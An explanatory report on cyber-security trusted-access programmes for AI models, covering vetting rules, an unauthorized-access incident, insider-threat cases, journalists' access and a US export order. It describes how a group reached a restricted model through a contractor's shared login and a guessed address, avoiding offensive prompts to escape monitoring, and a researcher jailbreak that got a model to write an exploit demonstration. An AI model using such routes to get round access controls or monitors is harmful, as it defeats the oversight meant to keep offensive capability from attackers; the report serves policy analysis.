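Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, and a company officer must sign off on each one. It wasn't yet accepting applications for products in early October, but by 2 December it had opened constrained products to firms with Defense Access if data retention is on. Unconstrained products remain unavailable. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme.

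Ordinary Daybreak approval excludes client work, so firms that want to serve clients must join OpenAI's partner programme. The *Daybreak Defense Network*, as it stood on 2 December, lets partners either build the models into a product with limited functions or run a service in which their own trained staff operate the model.

The two companies' rules are similar, but OpenAI handles partners more individually. Anthropic has firms fill in a form, while OpenAI reviews an expression of interest, contacts firms it considers a good fit, and helps them build and test the service. OpenAI's process allows a closer look at each partner but probably favours large firms. The partners in its August announcement, reprinted in Pipeline's *OpenAI Boosts Cyber Defenses with Daybreak Program Expansion*, included Accenture, IBM, KPMG and PwC, but also smaller specialists such as SpecterOps.

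If clients can't use the model themselves, nobody has to vet their staff for access, but the results could still reach a client that is a front for criminals. Anthropic asks how a service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, but its published list of questions doesn't include who the customers are. OpenAI says a project's safeguards "can include" identity checks and defined testing scopes, depending on the work.

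A security firm has to vet its own clients. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* advises service providers to write into their contracts which systems they may test and who can authorise riskier actions. It also advises them to keep records of what the model did, which would help an AI company investigate a complaint about a test.

Clients may overestimate what a firm's approval shows. Mondoo, a security software company, has publicised its acceptance into Anthropic's programme. Acceptance is some evidence that Mondoo is a genuine security business, but a client learns nothing from it about the employee who will handle its data.

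### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

A handful of people began using Mythos Preview without permission on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) was the first to report this, two weeks later, based on an anonymous source and documents.

The users who gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model belonged to a private Discord chat channel where people look for information about unreleased AI models. One of them worked for an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group used that person's login. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that they guessed the model's online address from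 details of Anthropic's past practices, which had leaked from Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models.

Tom's Hardware traced the leak at Mercor to a breach at another supplier, LiteLLM, which had allegedly relied on fake security credentials from a further supplier, Delve. Anthropic was thus exposed to failures at companies several steps down its supply chain.

The group says it did nothing harmful. One member told Bloomberg that they were "interested in playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc", according to Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model*. The group used screenshots and a live demonstration to prove that it had access, but outsiders can't confirm how it otherwise used the model. Members reportedly avoided offensive tasks to escape notice. If that worked, Anthropic's monitoring was better at detecting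 dangerous requests than at detecting unauthorized users.

Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's systems and had found no sign that its own systems were affected. At the start of May, EM360Tech noted that it was still unclear how long the access had lasted, whether the users had saved or shared any output, and whether they had reached other unreleased models, as Bloomberg's source claimed. AI Pulse's *US government suspects China-linked group accessed powerful AI model* (2026), a summary of a June article in The Verge, gives the duration as two weeks. By that account, the access would have ended at about the time Bloomberg published its report, but Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote two days later that the group still had it.

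The reports also don't establish whether the contractor's account had permission to use Mythos. If it did, the contractor misused real access by sharing it, and a stricter check on the contractor's staff or a security key might have helped. If it didn't, Anthropic or the vendor had hidden the model's address but hadn't blocked unauthorized accounts from using it, and the system should check every account's permission for every model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) attributes the failure to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those at the vendor.

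Anthropic's October rules for customers address some of these weaknesses. Red Team Access requires devices the organisation controls and logins that resist phishing, which both make an account harder to share. But the rules apply to organisations that join the programme, so they don't stop Anthropic from losing control of a model through a supplier paid to test it, such as the contractor in April.

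David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Simple arithmetic supports him. If 2,000 people have access and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of sharing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 86%. For a single team of 75 people, the chance is about 7%, which is a good reason to limit team sizes. With 100 such teams, however, it rises above 99%.

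The group in this incident had a member with a working login, which suggests that a foreign intelligence service would have needed only one cooperative contractor to get in, not sophisticated hacking. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, but that doesn't follow from the incident.

### Sound credentials, wrong person

Three criminal schemes from before these programmes existed give an idea of how today's checks would handle people with worse intentions.

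In 2023, three men from the security industry carried out ransomware attacks on several American companies. One of them, Ryan Goldberg, managed incident response at the security firm Sygnia, and another, Kevin Martin, negotiated with ransomware gangs for clients of DigitalMint. The three used software from the criminal group ALPHV BlackCat, which took 20% of any ransom. One victim paid about $1.2 million. US prosecutors charged Goldberg and Martin in 2025, and both pleaded guilty that December.

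Both men would probably have passed an identity check, and both worked for real security companies. A background check misses criminals who haven't been caught yet. Anthropic's bans on extortion and ransomware would have justified removing the men but wouldn't have revealed what they were doing.

Stored prompts would have offered the best chance of catching the men. If they had used an AI model to break in, a reviewer could have asked why they were attacking a company that wasn't a client, but only if the reviewer knew who the clients were. The men could also have avoided this review by using the gang's ready-made software without an AI model.

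Peter Williams held a more senior post, as general manager of Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Over about three years he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. He pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors put his earnings at about $1.3 million and his employer's losses at $35 million.

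A check on Williams's past would have counted in his favour, since he had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. A company might also have asked a manager like him to apply for access or to sign off on a service for clients, and his attestation would have given little assurance because he was the thief.

Anthropic requires limits on outgoing network connections for Red Team Access, but Williams took the files out on a portable hard drive. A firm could block such drives on its laptops or require a second person to approve every transfer of a finished exploit, but neither measure is on Anthropic's list. Monitoring by the AI company wouldn't have helped much either, because Williams stole tools that his colleagues had made for legitimate customers, and the prompts used to make such tools could all have been proper.

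North Korean workers have fooled employers by using other people's identities. In 2024, KnowBe4, an American company that trains office staff to recognise scams, hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. The engineer was a North Korean using a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI. The background check found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real person with a clean record.

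KnowBe4 sent the new employee's laptop to an address where an accomplice could keep it running while the worker controlled it from abroad. The laptop began loading malware almost immediately, KnowBe4's security software raised an alarm, and the company cut off the laptop the same day. Christina Chapman ran a larger operation of this kind from her home in Arizona, helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. In July 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

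Anthropic requires the same kind of background check for Red Team Access that failed at KnowBe4. A company-controlled laptop and a security key wouldn't have kept the intruder out, since the company would have sent both to the accomplice. Malware protection on the laptop did catch the intruder, but Anthropic requires that only for Specialized Access. It also worked because the intruder installed malware, and one who only asked an AI model for exploits and copied down the answers might have gone undetected for much longer.

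A live selfie compared with a physical identity document would have been harder to get past, although a good forgery might still have worked. Giving every member of a 75-person red team the check that Anthropic uses for individual applicants would cost less than $150, at the price Wybitul gives for a commercial check. If the check were as accurate as the best product in the US government's test of the whole process, it would wrongly reject about eight honest members on the first attempt. An employer could resolve those cases in person, which is much harder for an AI company dealing with strangers online.

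### Firms that work for armies, spies and police

Williams broke the law by selling exploits to a Russian broker, but his employer normally sold them to the US government and its allies. An AI company has to decide whether to help with that business.

In October, Anthropic's help page included a caution about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The reason given was a higher risk that someone would pass on or repurpose the capabilities. Anthropic didn't say that it refused all such firms, and it has since removed the caution from the page.

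The caution can't have been about government users in general, because a government red team can apply for Red Team Access, and SiliconANGLE reported in April that the US National Security Agency already had Mythos. One possible reason for treating contractors differently is that Anthropic can at least set terms for an agency that uses the model directly. When a contractor sells an agency a hacking tool it built, Anthropic has an agreement only with the contractor, and the agency can use the tool on anyone.

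Spyware makers are the hardest case. NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the phone spyware Pegasus, says that it sells only to vetted government agencies, for use against crime and terrorism, and that those agencies choose the targets. This is delegated vetting for a product that can be used as a weapon. In 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist after finding that foreign governments had used its tools against people such as journalists and activists, so any checks NSO made on its customers had failed to protect those people.

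Firms that sell to governments have a serious counter-argument. Police with a court order may need to get into a suspect's phone, and the suspect won't sign a contract allowing it. Intelligence services need exploits to watch hostile states, and if careful companies can't supply them, agencies may buy from less careful ones. Many contractors also do no offensive work. A firm that protects an army's email faces some of the most capable attackers in the world, so it would be odd to give it weaker tools than a firm that protects a supermarket. Anthropic recognises the value of government work in its own rules, since the accreditations that can qualify a testing firm for Red Team Access include CHECK, a British scheme for testing government systems.

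These arguments are much stronger for defensive contractors than for spyware makers, which suggests checking whose systems a firm attacks as well as who pays it. The October page had a rule that did this by defining a managed service as work "on code and systems the customer owns or operates". A contractor testing an army's network would meet that definition, but a company breaking into strangers' phones for the same army would not. The December page no longer includes those words, although Red Team Access still covers only authorised testing.

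OpenAI requires proper authorisation but doesn't specify in its rules whether a court order counts as authorisation when a phone's owner has not agreed. It also doesn't publish how it weighs an applicant's work for a government.

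## Where do journalists and human-rights investigators fit?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists journalists or human-rights investigators among the people its programme is for. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic recommended its lowest tier for security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, bug-bounty hunters and individual researchers. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced $1 billion in subsidised access and support, and included nonprofits among the groups that can ask for help. By then OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces, some of them in law enforcement.

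No published rule excludes reporters, but they have to apply under another category, and the conditions on permission, identity and stored data fit their work badly.

### Finding spyware on a phone

Much of the evidence about spyware comes from a few small groups outside the security industry. The best known are Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, Amnesty International's Security Lab and the rights group Access Now. According to CPJ's *Access Now*, Citizen Lab and Access Now reported in May 2024 that Pegasus spyware had been used against at least five journalists, including exiles from Russia and Belarus.

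Investigators usually examine a phone by copying its data and searching the copy for traces known from earlier infections, such as web addresses or the names of hidden programs. Amnesty publishes a free tool for this, the Mobile Verification Toolkit. A match suggests an infection, but a clean result doesn't rule one out, because new spyware may leave different traces.

Sometimes the copy also contains the attack itself. In 2021, Citizen Lab re-examined data from a Saudi activist's phone and found PDF and Photoshop files that were labelled as GIF images and built to exploit a flaw in Apple's software. It sent them to Apple, which released a fix within a week. Victims often can't help with the search because they may not have noticed anything. *There’s a New Global Cybersecurity Threat Outpacing Regulation, and It’s Not AI* (Hill, 2026) describes evidence that an Israeli spyware operation could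 infect phones just by displaying an advertisement.

Commercial security firms only partly cover attacks on civil society. Potter (2026), in *The threat intelligence industry has a blind spot*, reports that Citizen Lab director Ron Deibert argues the firms' reports overlook these attacks. Paganini (2026), in *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite*, reports that European spyware victims face years of legal battles while governments cite national security. A laboratory's findings may therefore be the only explanation a victim gets.

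Reporters and rights groups also analyze malicious files that sources receive and check whether leaked emails are genuine, for example by testing the digital signatures that mail servers attach. They test companies' claims too. In 2020, Citizen Lab examined Zoom's app and found that its encryption was weaker than the company's documentation stated.

### Which of this work the safeguards block

In July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 were meant to block. The table applies that list to investigators' tasks. Newer models may behave differently.

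| Task | Intended treatment by Fable 5's safeguards |
|---|---|
| Explaining a hacking campaign for a news story | Allowed |
| Searching logs for signs of an intruder | Allowed |
| Taking malware apart to see how it works | Allowed |
| Identifying people or networks from public sources, scanning public servers, dark web research | Often blocked |
| Turning a flaw found on a phone into a working exploit | Blocked |
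| Modifying or debugging spyware | Blocked |

The "often blocked" row matters a lot for spyware research. In 2018, Citizen Lab scanned the internet for servers that behaved like Pegasus servers and found suspected infections in 45 countries. Anthropic considers such work low-risk but still blocks much of it to avoid missing dangerous requests.

The status of malware analysis is less clear than it appears in the table. In an early October version of its help page, Anthropic warned that the safeguards on its general models might interrupt this work, and it now lists malware analysis among the uses of Defense Access. An investigator without that access can probably get some help, but can't rely on it.

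There seems to be no published case of a newsroom or human-rights lab running into these blocks. The closest cases are the AppSec Santa newsletter, whose author needed Anthropic's approval before Claude would explain a computer worm, and Hugging Face, whose staff ran into blocks after a break-in at the company. These cases make it likely that spyware investigators get blocked too, but they don't show how often.

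### Permission from the people under investigation

OpenAI allows Daybreak only for systems, accounts, networks or data that users own, operate or have explicit authorisation to analyse. A journalist who suspects spyware can authorise an examination of her own phone. Read literally, though, the rule excludes most leaks, even those a reporter may lawfully receive and publish, because a company whose records have leaked won't agree to let a reporter study them.

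Reporters also find flaws that nobody asked them to look for. In October 2021, Josh Renaud of the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* discovered that a Missouri state website was exposing teachers' Social Security numbers in its source code, which any browser can display. The newspaper warned the state and held the story until officials had removed the pages. Missouri's governor nevertheless called Renaud's discovery hacking and asked for a criminal investigation. Four months later, a prosecutor declined to bring charges.

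Renaud didn't need an AI model to read a web page. A reporter who needed one for a similar story couldn't show that the website's owner had authorised the work. An AI company would have trouble making an exception, because a criminal probing the same website could also claim to be exposing a danger to the public.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on client work apply to a helpline that examines an activist's phone. The device belongs to someone else, but the activist pays nothing and may not count as a client. If the activist does count, the helpline would need further approval from Anthropic and might have to join an OpenAI partner programme built around security firms.

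### Who counts as a journalist?

If the companies decided to admit journalists as a group, they would need to define "journalist". Courts and governments have tried status tests, which depend on a person's employer, income or press card, and functional tests, which depend on what the person does.

Professional status is easier to check. In France, a commission of journalists and publishers issues press cards to people who earn most of their income from journalism. Florida's shield law, which limits when courts can make reporters reveal their sources, covers employees and contractors of news organisations but expressly leaves out book authors. Rules like these would exclude someone who spends two years investigating a spyware company for a book while living on another income.

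Governments that issue press credentials can also withdraw them. Belarus has fined journalists for working for foreign outlets without official accreditation. In October 2025, reporters from most major American news organisations handed in their Pentagon passes because they wouldn't accept new restrictions on reporting. An AI company that relied on such passes would then have treated those reporters as less trustworthy.

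Government credentials are especially awkward for spyware research because governments are often the suspects. Some already use AI for surveillance. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities used Claude to rate how politically sensitive people's posts were and pick targets for questioning or closer monitoring.

A functional test identifies journalists by the work they do, so it doesn't depend on a press card. In 1972, the US Supreme Court refused to give reporters a constitutional right to protect their sources from grand juries, partly because it would then have to decide who qualified. It thought press freedom belonged to the "lonely pamphleteer" as much as to a big publisher. In 1998, a federal appeals court adopted a three-part test for who qualifies: the person must be doing investigative reporting, gathering news, and intending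 from the start to share it with the public. Mark Madden, who recorded commentary for a professional wrestling company's telephone hotline, failed the test because the company supplied his material.

This test would cover freelancers and probably much of Citizen Lab's work, but it depends on intent, which an AI company can't observe. A judge applies it to one person after the events, with lawyers arguing both sides, whereas Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days. Mistakes also have different consequences, since a court that wrongly protects someone loses a piece of evidence, while an AI company that wrongly approves someone may help with further attacks.

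People with bad intentions do pose as reporters. In 2024, the security firm Mandiant described Iranian hackers who pretended to work for outlets such as *The Washington Post* and *The Economist* to win their targets' trust. Police have done it too. In 2007, an FBI agent posing as an Associated Press journalist sent a teenager suspected of making bomb threats a link that installed software revealing the teenager's location.

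A passport check would stop some of these impostors, but not someone who really works as a reporter. Pablo González, a Spanish-Russian freelancer, covered conflicts for Spanish media for years before Poland arrested him in 2022 on suspicion of spying for Russian military intelligence. He denied it. Russia received him in a prisoner exchange in 2024, and Vladimir Putin met him at the airport. Even if the accusation is true, his published articles would have let him pass both a status test and a functional test.

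These impostors wanted access to people, so their cases don't show how many impostors would apply for access to an AI model. Investigators themselves are aware of the problem. The Washington Times quotes John Scott-Railton, a senior researcher at Citizen Lab, as saying that models must be able to tell a real situation from a role-play invented by hackers.

The companies could avoid defining journalism. Being a reporter doesn't show that someone can handle malware safely, and many of the best spyware investigators aren't reporters. It would make more sense to list phone forensics for people at risk as qualifying defensive work, and to accept published investigations or a reference from an established laboratory as evidence. An impostor could still get in. A spyware maker with Defense Access might learn how analysts would detect its product. That is a real risk, but a smaller one than giving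 it help with writing the spyware.

### What the programmes store about sources

Reporters protect sources partly by keeping few records and letting few people see them. The trusted access programmes create more records and let more people see them. Individual applicants hand over a government ID, which some reporters dislike as much as researchers who work under pseudonyms do. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* states that the company can't make exceptions to its general ID check.

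The prompts are the greater danger because they can include a full copy of a source's phone, with its messages, contacts and photographs. Even a single malicious link can identify someone if the attacker made it for one target. Because Anthropic requires data retention and by default has people review flagged requests, a stranger may read this material. Spyware analysis resembles an attack, so it is probably flagged more often than ordinary reporting.

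Stored material can also reach a court or a government. In 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers and other publishers suing the company wanted evidence. Most of the affected users had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

Governments already ask technology companies for reporters' records. In January 2021, US prosecutors obtained a secret court order to get the email logs of four *New York Times* reporters from Google, which ran the newspaper's email. Google objected, and the government eventually dropped the demand. The Department of Justice restricted such demands in 2022 and withdrew those restrictions in 2025.

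Shield laws may be little help here, since many protect a reporter from having to testify but don't clearly cover records that another company holds. The PRESS Act, a federal bill, would have covered phone and internet companies' records. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2024, but the Senate did not.

No government demand for a journalist's security-related prompts seems to have become public. A government could make such a demand through a secret order, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that none has been made.

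Investigators can limit the data they expose to an AI provider. The Mobile Verification Toolkit runs on their own computer, so they can search a phone's data there and send the AI model only a suspicious file, with names removed. They can also run an open-weight model themselves. Hugging Face noted that when its staff did this, the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials in it, stayed on the company's own systems. For a sensitive source, keeping the data private may matter more than any loss of quality.

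### Three ways to apply

Suppose a freelance reporter in Madrid suspects there is spyware on a source's phone. She could apply to Anthropic for Defense Access as an individual researcher, but her legal name would be attached to her prompts. If someone demanded those prompts, she would have no employer's lawyers to help her. At OpenAI she would also need a physical security key, and she would get looser safeguards only on older models.

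If she worked for a newspaper or a nonprofit, her employer could apply instead, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would normally check every reporter's identity. A newspaper can also try to negotiate zero data retention, and if it learns of a demand for records, it can fight that demand in court.

The newspaper would have to manage access carefully, because on Claude's Team plan even the sports desk would get Defense Access. An Enterprise plan would be safer. A nonprofit newsroom could apply for OpenAI's subsidy, but a small commercial one doesn't obviously qualify. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* asks applicants what their organisation protects and tells them not to submit confidential information, so a newsroom would have to explain why it needs help without describing its investigation.

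The third route is to take the phone to a laboratory. Access Now's *Digital Security* describes a free helpline for journalists, activists and media organisations, which has helped more than 3,000 members of civil society. The reporter then needs no special access to an AI model, and people who have seen many infections examine the evidence. Their experience matters because a false report of spyware could discredit both her and her source.

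For a single suspicious phone, an examination by a specialist laboratory such as Citizen Lab is usually the best choice. The main weakness is capacity, since there are few such laboratories and each case takes skilled work. The laboratories are also obvious targets. In 2018 and 2019, men using false identities met two Citizen Lab researchers and questioned them about their work on Pegasus.

The laboratories may struggle to get more than Defense Access. Rebuilding an attack to learn how it worked can count as exploit development, which requires Red Team Access. Apple credited Citizen Lab with finding a flaw in 2023. Anthropic accepts a recent CVE credit as evidence from a testing firm, but doesn't say whether a university laboratory counts as one or how recent the credit must be. A laboratory that applied as an in-house red team would need proof of a formal security programme, which a small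 nonprofit is unlikely to have.

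## What happened when the United States made nationality the test?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a government licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners regardless of their job, record or permission to test a system, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve a Canadian penetration tester with a signed contract but not to serve an American criminal. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

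### From the letter to the withdrawal

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after Anthropic released the models. He required a licence for any transfer "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic didn't comply.

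Anthropic explained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at the US firm Spencer Fane. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

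Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Even full identity checks wouldn't have solved the problem, because a driving licence doesn't show nationality and a passport can make a permitted user look barred. News reports and Anthropic wrote of "foreign nationals", but the letter used the term "foreign person", which in US export rules excludes lawful permanent residents. Someone with an Indian passport and a green card would therefore have been allowed to use the models.

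Nationality was even harder to check for business customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned its clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that foreign employees and contractors can reach a model through a company's internal tools, automated agents or other connected software. Anthropic sees a request from the company's account but may not know who is behind it.

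Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

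The second letter in effect replaced nationality with employer as the test. A French engineer could use Mythos 5 again only if they worked at an approved company. Americans outside the approved organisations also remained without it, even though the order had never applied to them, because Anthropic restored the model only to the approved group.

Lutnick withdrew the order for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

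In its own, more specific list of commitments, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to major new models and their safeguards, and to notify them quickly when someone finds a serious jailbreak (a way around the safeguards). It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the technique behind the dispute in more than 99% of cases.

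Lutnick's letter allows the department to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

In his first letter, Lutnick gave one reason, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter did not detail the concern.

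The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (summarised in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* gives a different reason, a concern that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. That would be a failure to control accounts, not a weak filter on Fable 5.

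Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read the Amazon paper, also thought the researchers hadn't bypassed anything.

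These tests are good evidence that the Amazon demonstration gave attackers little they didn't already have. They don't rule out a better jailbreak that would release more of Mythos's abilities, and Anthropic itself doubts that any company can prevent all jailbreaks. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case that if officials believed foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later.

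That argument supports a quick suspension, but not one limited to foreigners, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Officials probably made nationality the test because export law, which is about foreigners, was the power they could use fastest.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation carries out such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true, because a strong safeguard might still be too weak for a very capable model. The government has not published an assessment that would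 settle whether the safeguards were strong enough.

Some observers suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. A grudge could explain why the government singled out Anthropic, but so could an alarming report about only that company's model.

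### How using a model could count as an export

US export rules cover technology, meaning the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Since a person can carry information home in their head, the rules treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If an engineer in Ohio shows a Brazilian colleague the plans for a controlled machine, their employer may need the same licence as if it had posted the plans to Brazil.

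The deemed export rule exempts naturalised citizens and permanent residents, according to *Deemed exports*, a guide from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). If someone holds citizenship in two foreign countries, BIS generally goes by the more recent citizenship. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* says the rule also exempts people with certain protection under immigration law, including refugees.

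Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Kessler told the House committee that such letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications. The department has regularly sent such letters to American chip firms about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). No earlier letter had applied to every foreigner.

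Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- **Emerging technology:** the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Military intelligence:** the export regulations let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

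An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the Act requires. They also asked whether it had judged all models by the same standard.

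The second power matches the reason Lutnick gave, but it concerns particular countries, and he applied it to every foreign country. The department could argue that a user in Canada might pass the model's answers to Chinese intelligence, but a user in Texas could do the same, and the order did not restrict that user.

Both grounds also hold only if using a model counts as an export. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question sends text to a server and gets text back. They never receive the model's parameters, so they can't run it themselves. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

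BIS had not previously treated remote access as an export. In 2009, it advised that selling computing power over the internet isn't subject to the export rules unless the provider exports controlled software or technology. DeButts (2014) explains that providers therefore didn't have to police what their customers did, although they remained responsible for what they knew. BIS issued further opinions on cloud services in 2011 and 2014, and companies have relied on all three.

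An answer in BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) is closer to the case of Fable 5. A penetration tester with clients abroad asked about running testing software remotely from a server in the United States, and BIS replied that this is not an export and needs no licence. The tester operated the software for the clients, so the answer doesn't directly cover a foreigner who operates it alone. But BIS based its answer on where the software ran, and Fable 5 also ran on a company's servers.

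The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, which its supporters presumably thought existing law didn't cover.

The department has two possible replies. One is that access can amount to copying, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to something like the source code. It is hard to see why such laborious copying should matter for models but not for ordinary programs.

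Rozenshtein raises the other reply, that a model's answer can itself be controlled technology, for instance if it explains how to build a controlled hacking tool. This is the better argument, because the user does receive the answer. But it would justify requiring a licence only for those answers, and Lutnick's order covered the whole model. Anthropic would have needed a licence even to let a foreigner in Chicago ask Fable 5 for a recipe.

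### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada who had been building its product with Fable 5. Legion called the harm of losing access "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). That was probably an exaggeration, since Claude Opus 4.8 and other companies' models were still available, but losing a main tool without warning would disrupt any small software firm.

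Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export-control and emergency-powers laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported that Legion also said no existing export classification covered access to a model hosted online.

Legion dropped its case once the department had lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. (Spencer Fane represented Legion, so its criticism of the settlement with Anthropic isn't neutral.) No court ruled on the department's legal theory, so the department can use it again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

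### An earlier attempt to control hacking tools

Governments had already tried to write export controls for hacking tools, and the United States needed more than eight years to put a workable version into force. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013, they agreed to control the systems that create, deliver or direct "intrusion software", which is roughly software that gets past a device's defences to take data or change how the device behaves. They were worried about companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

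BIS proposed a US version in 2015. More than 300 companies, universities and others sent comments, many arguing that the proposal was so broad it would hinder legitimate security work, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. An American researcher might have needed a licence to explain a flaw to the foreign company that had to fix it. BIS abandoned the proposal and went back to the other Wassenaar countries to renegotiate.

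In 2017, those countries agreed to exempt technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to get it fixed. Incident response means exchanging the information those people need to deal with an attack. BIS counts bug-bounty organisers, software developers and companies' security teams among the people responsible. A researcher in Boston can therefore send a Korean manufacturer an exploit and an explanation of how it works without asking the US government.

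The US rule that followed took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It controls the tools that deliver and direct exploits, and the know-how for developing exploits, but not exploits themselves or published software. A licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets companies send most of the controlled products to most customers without applying for a licence.

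The table compares the June order with that exception, as it appeared in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* on 6 August 2026. Sanctions and other export rules can still block a sale that the exception allows.

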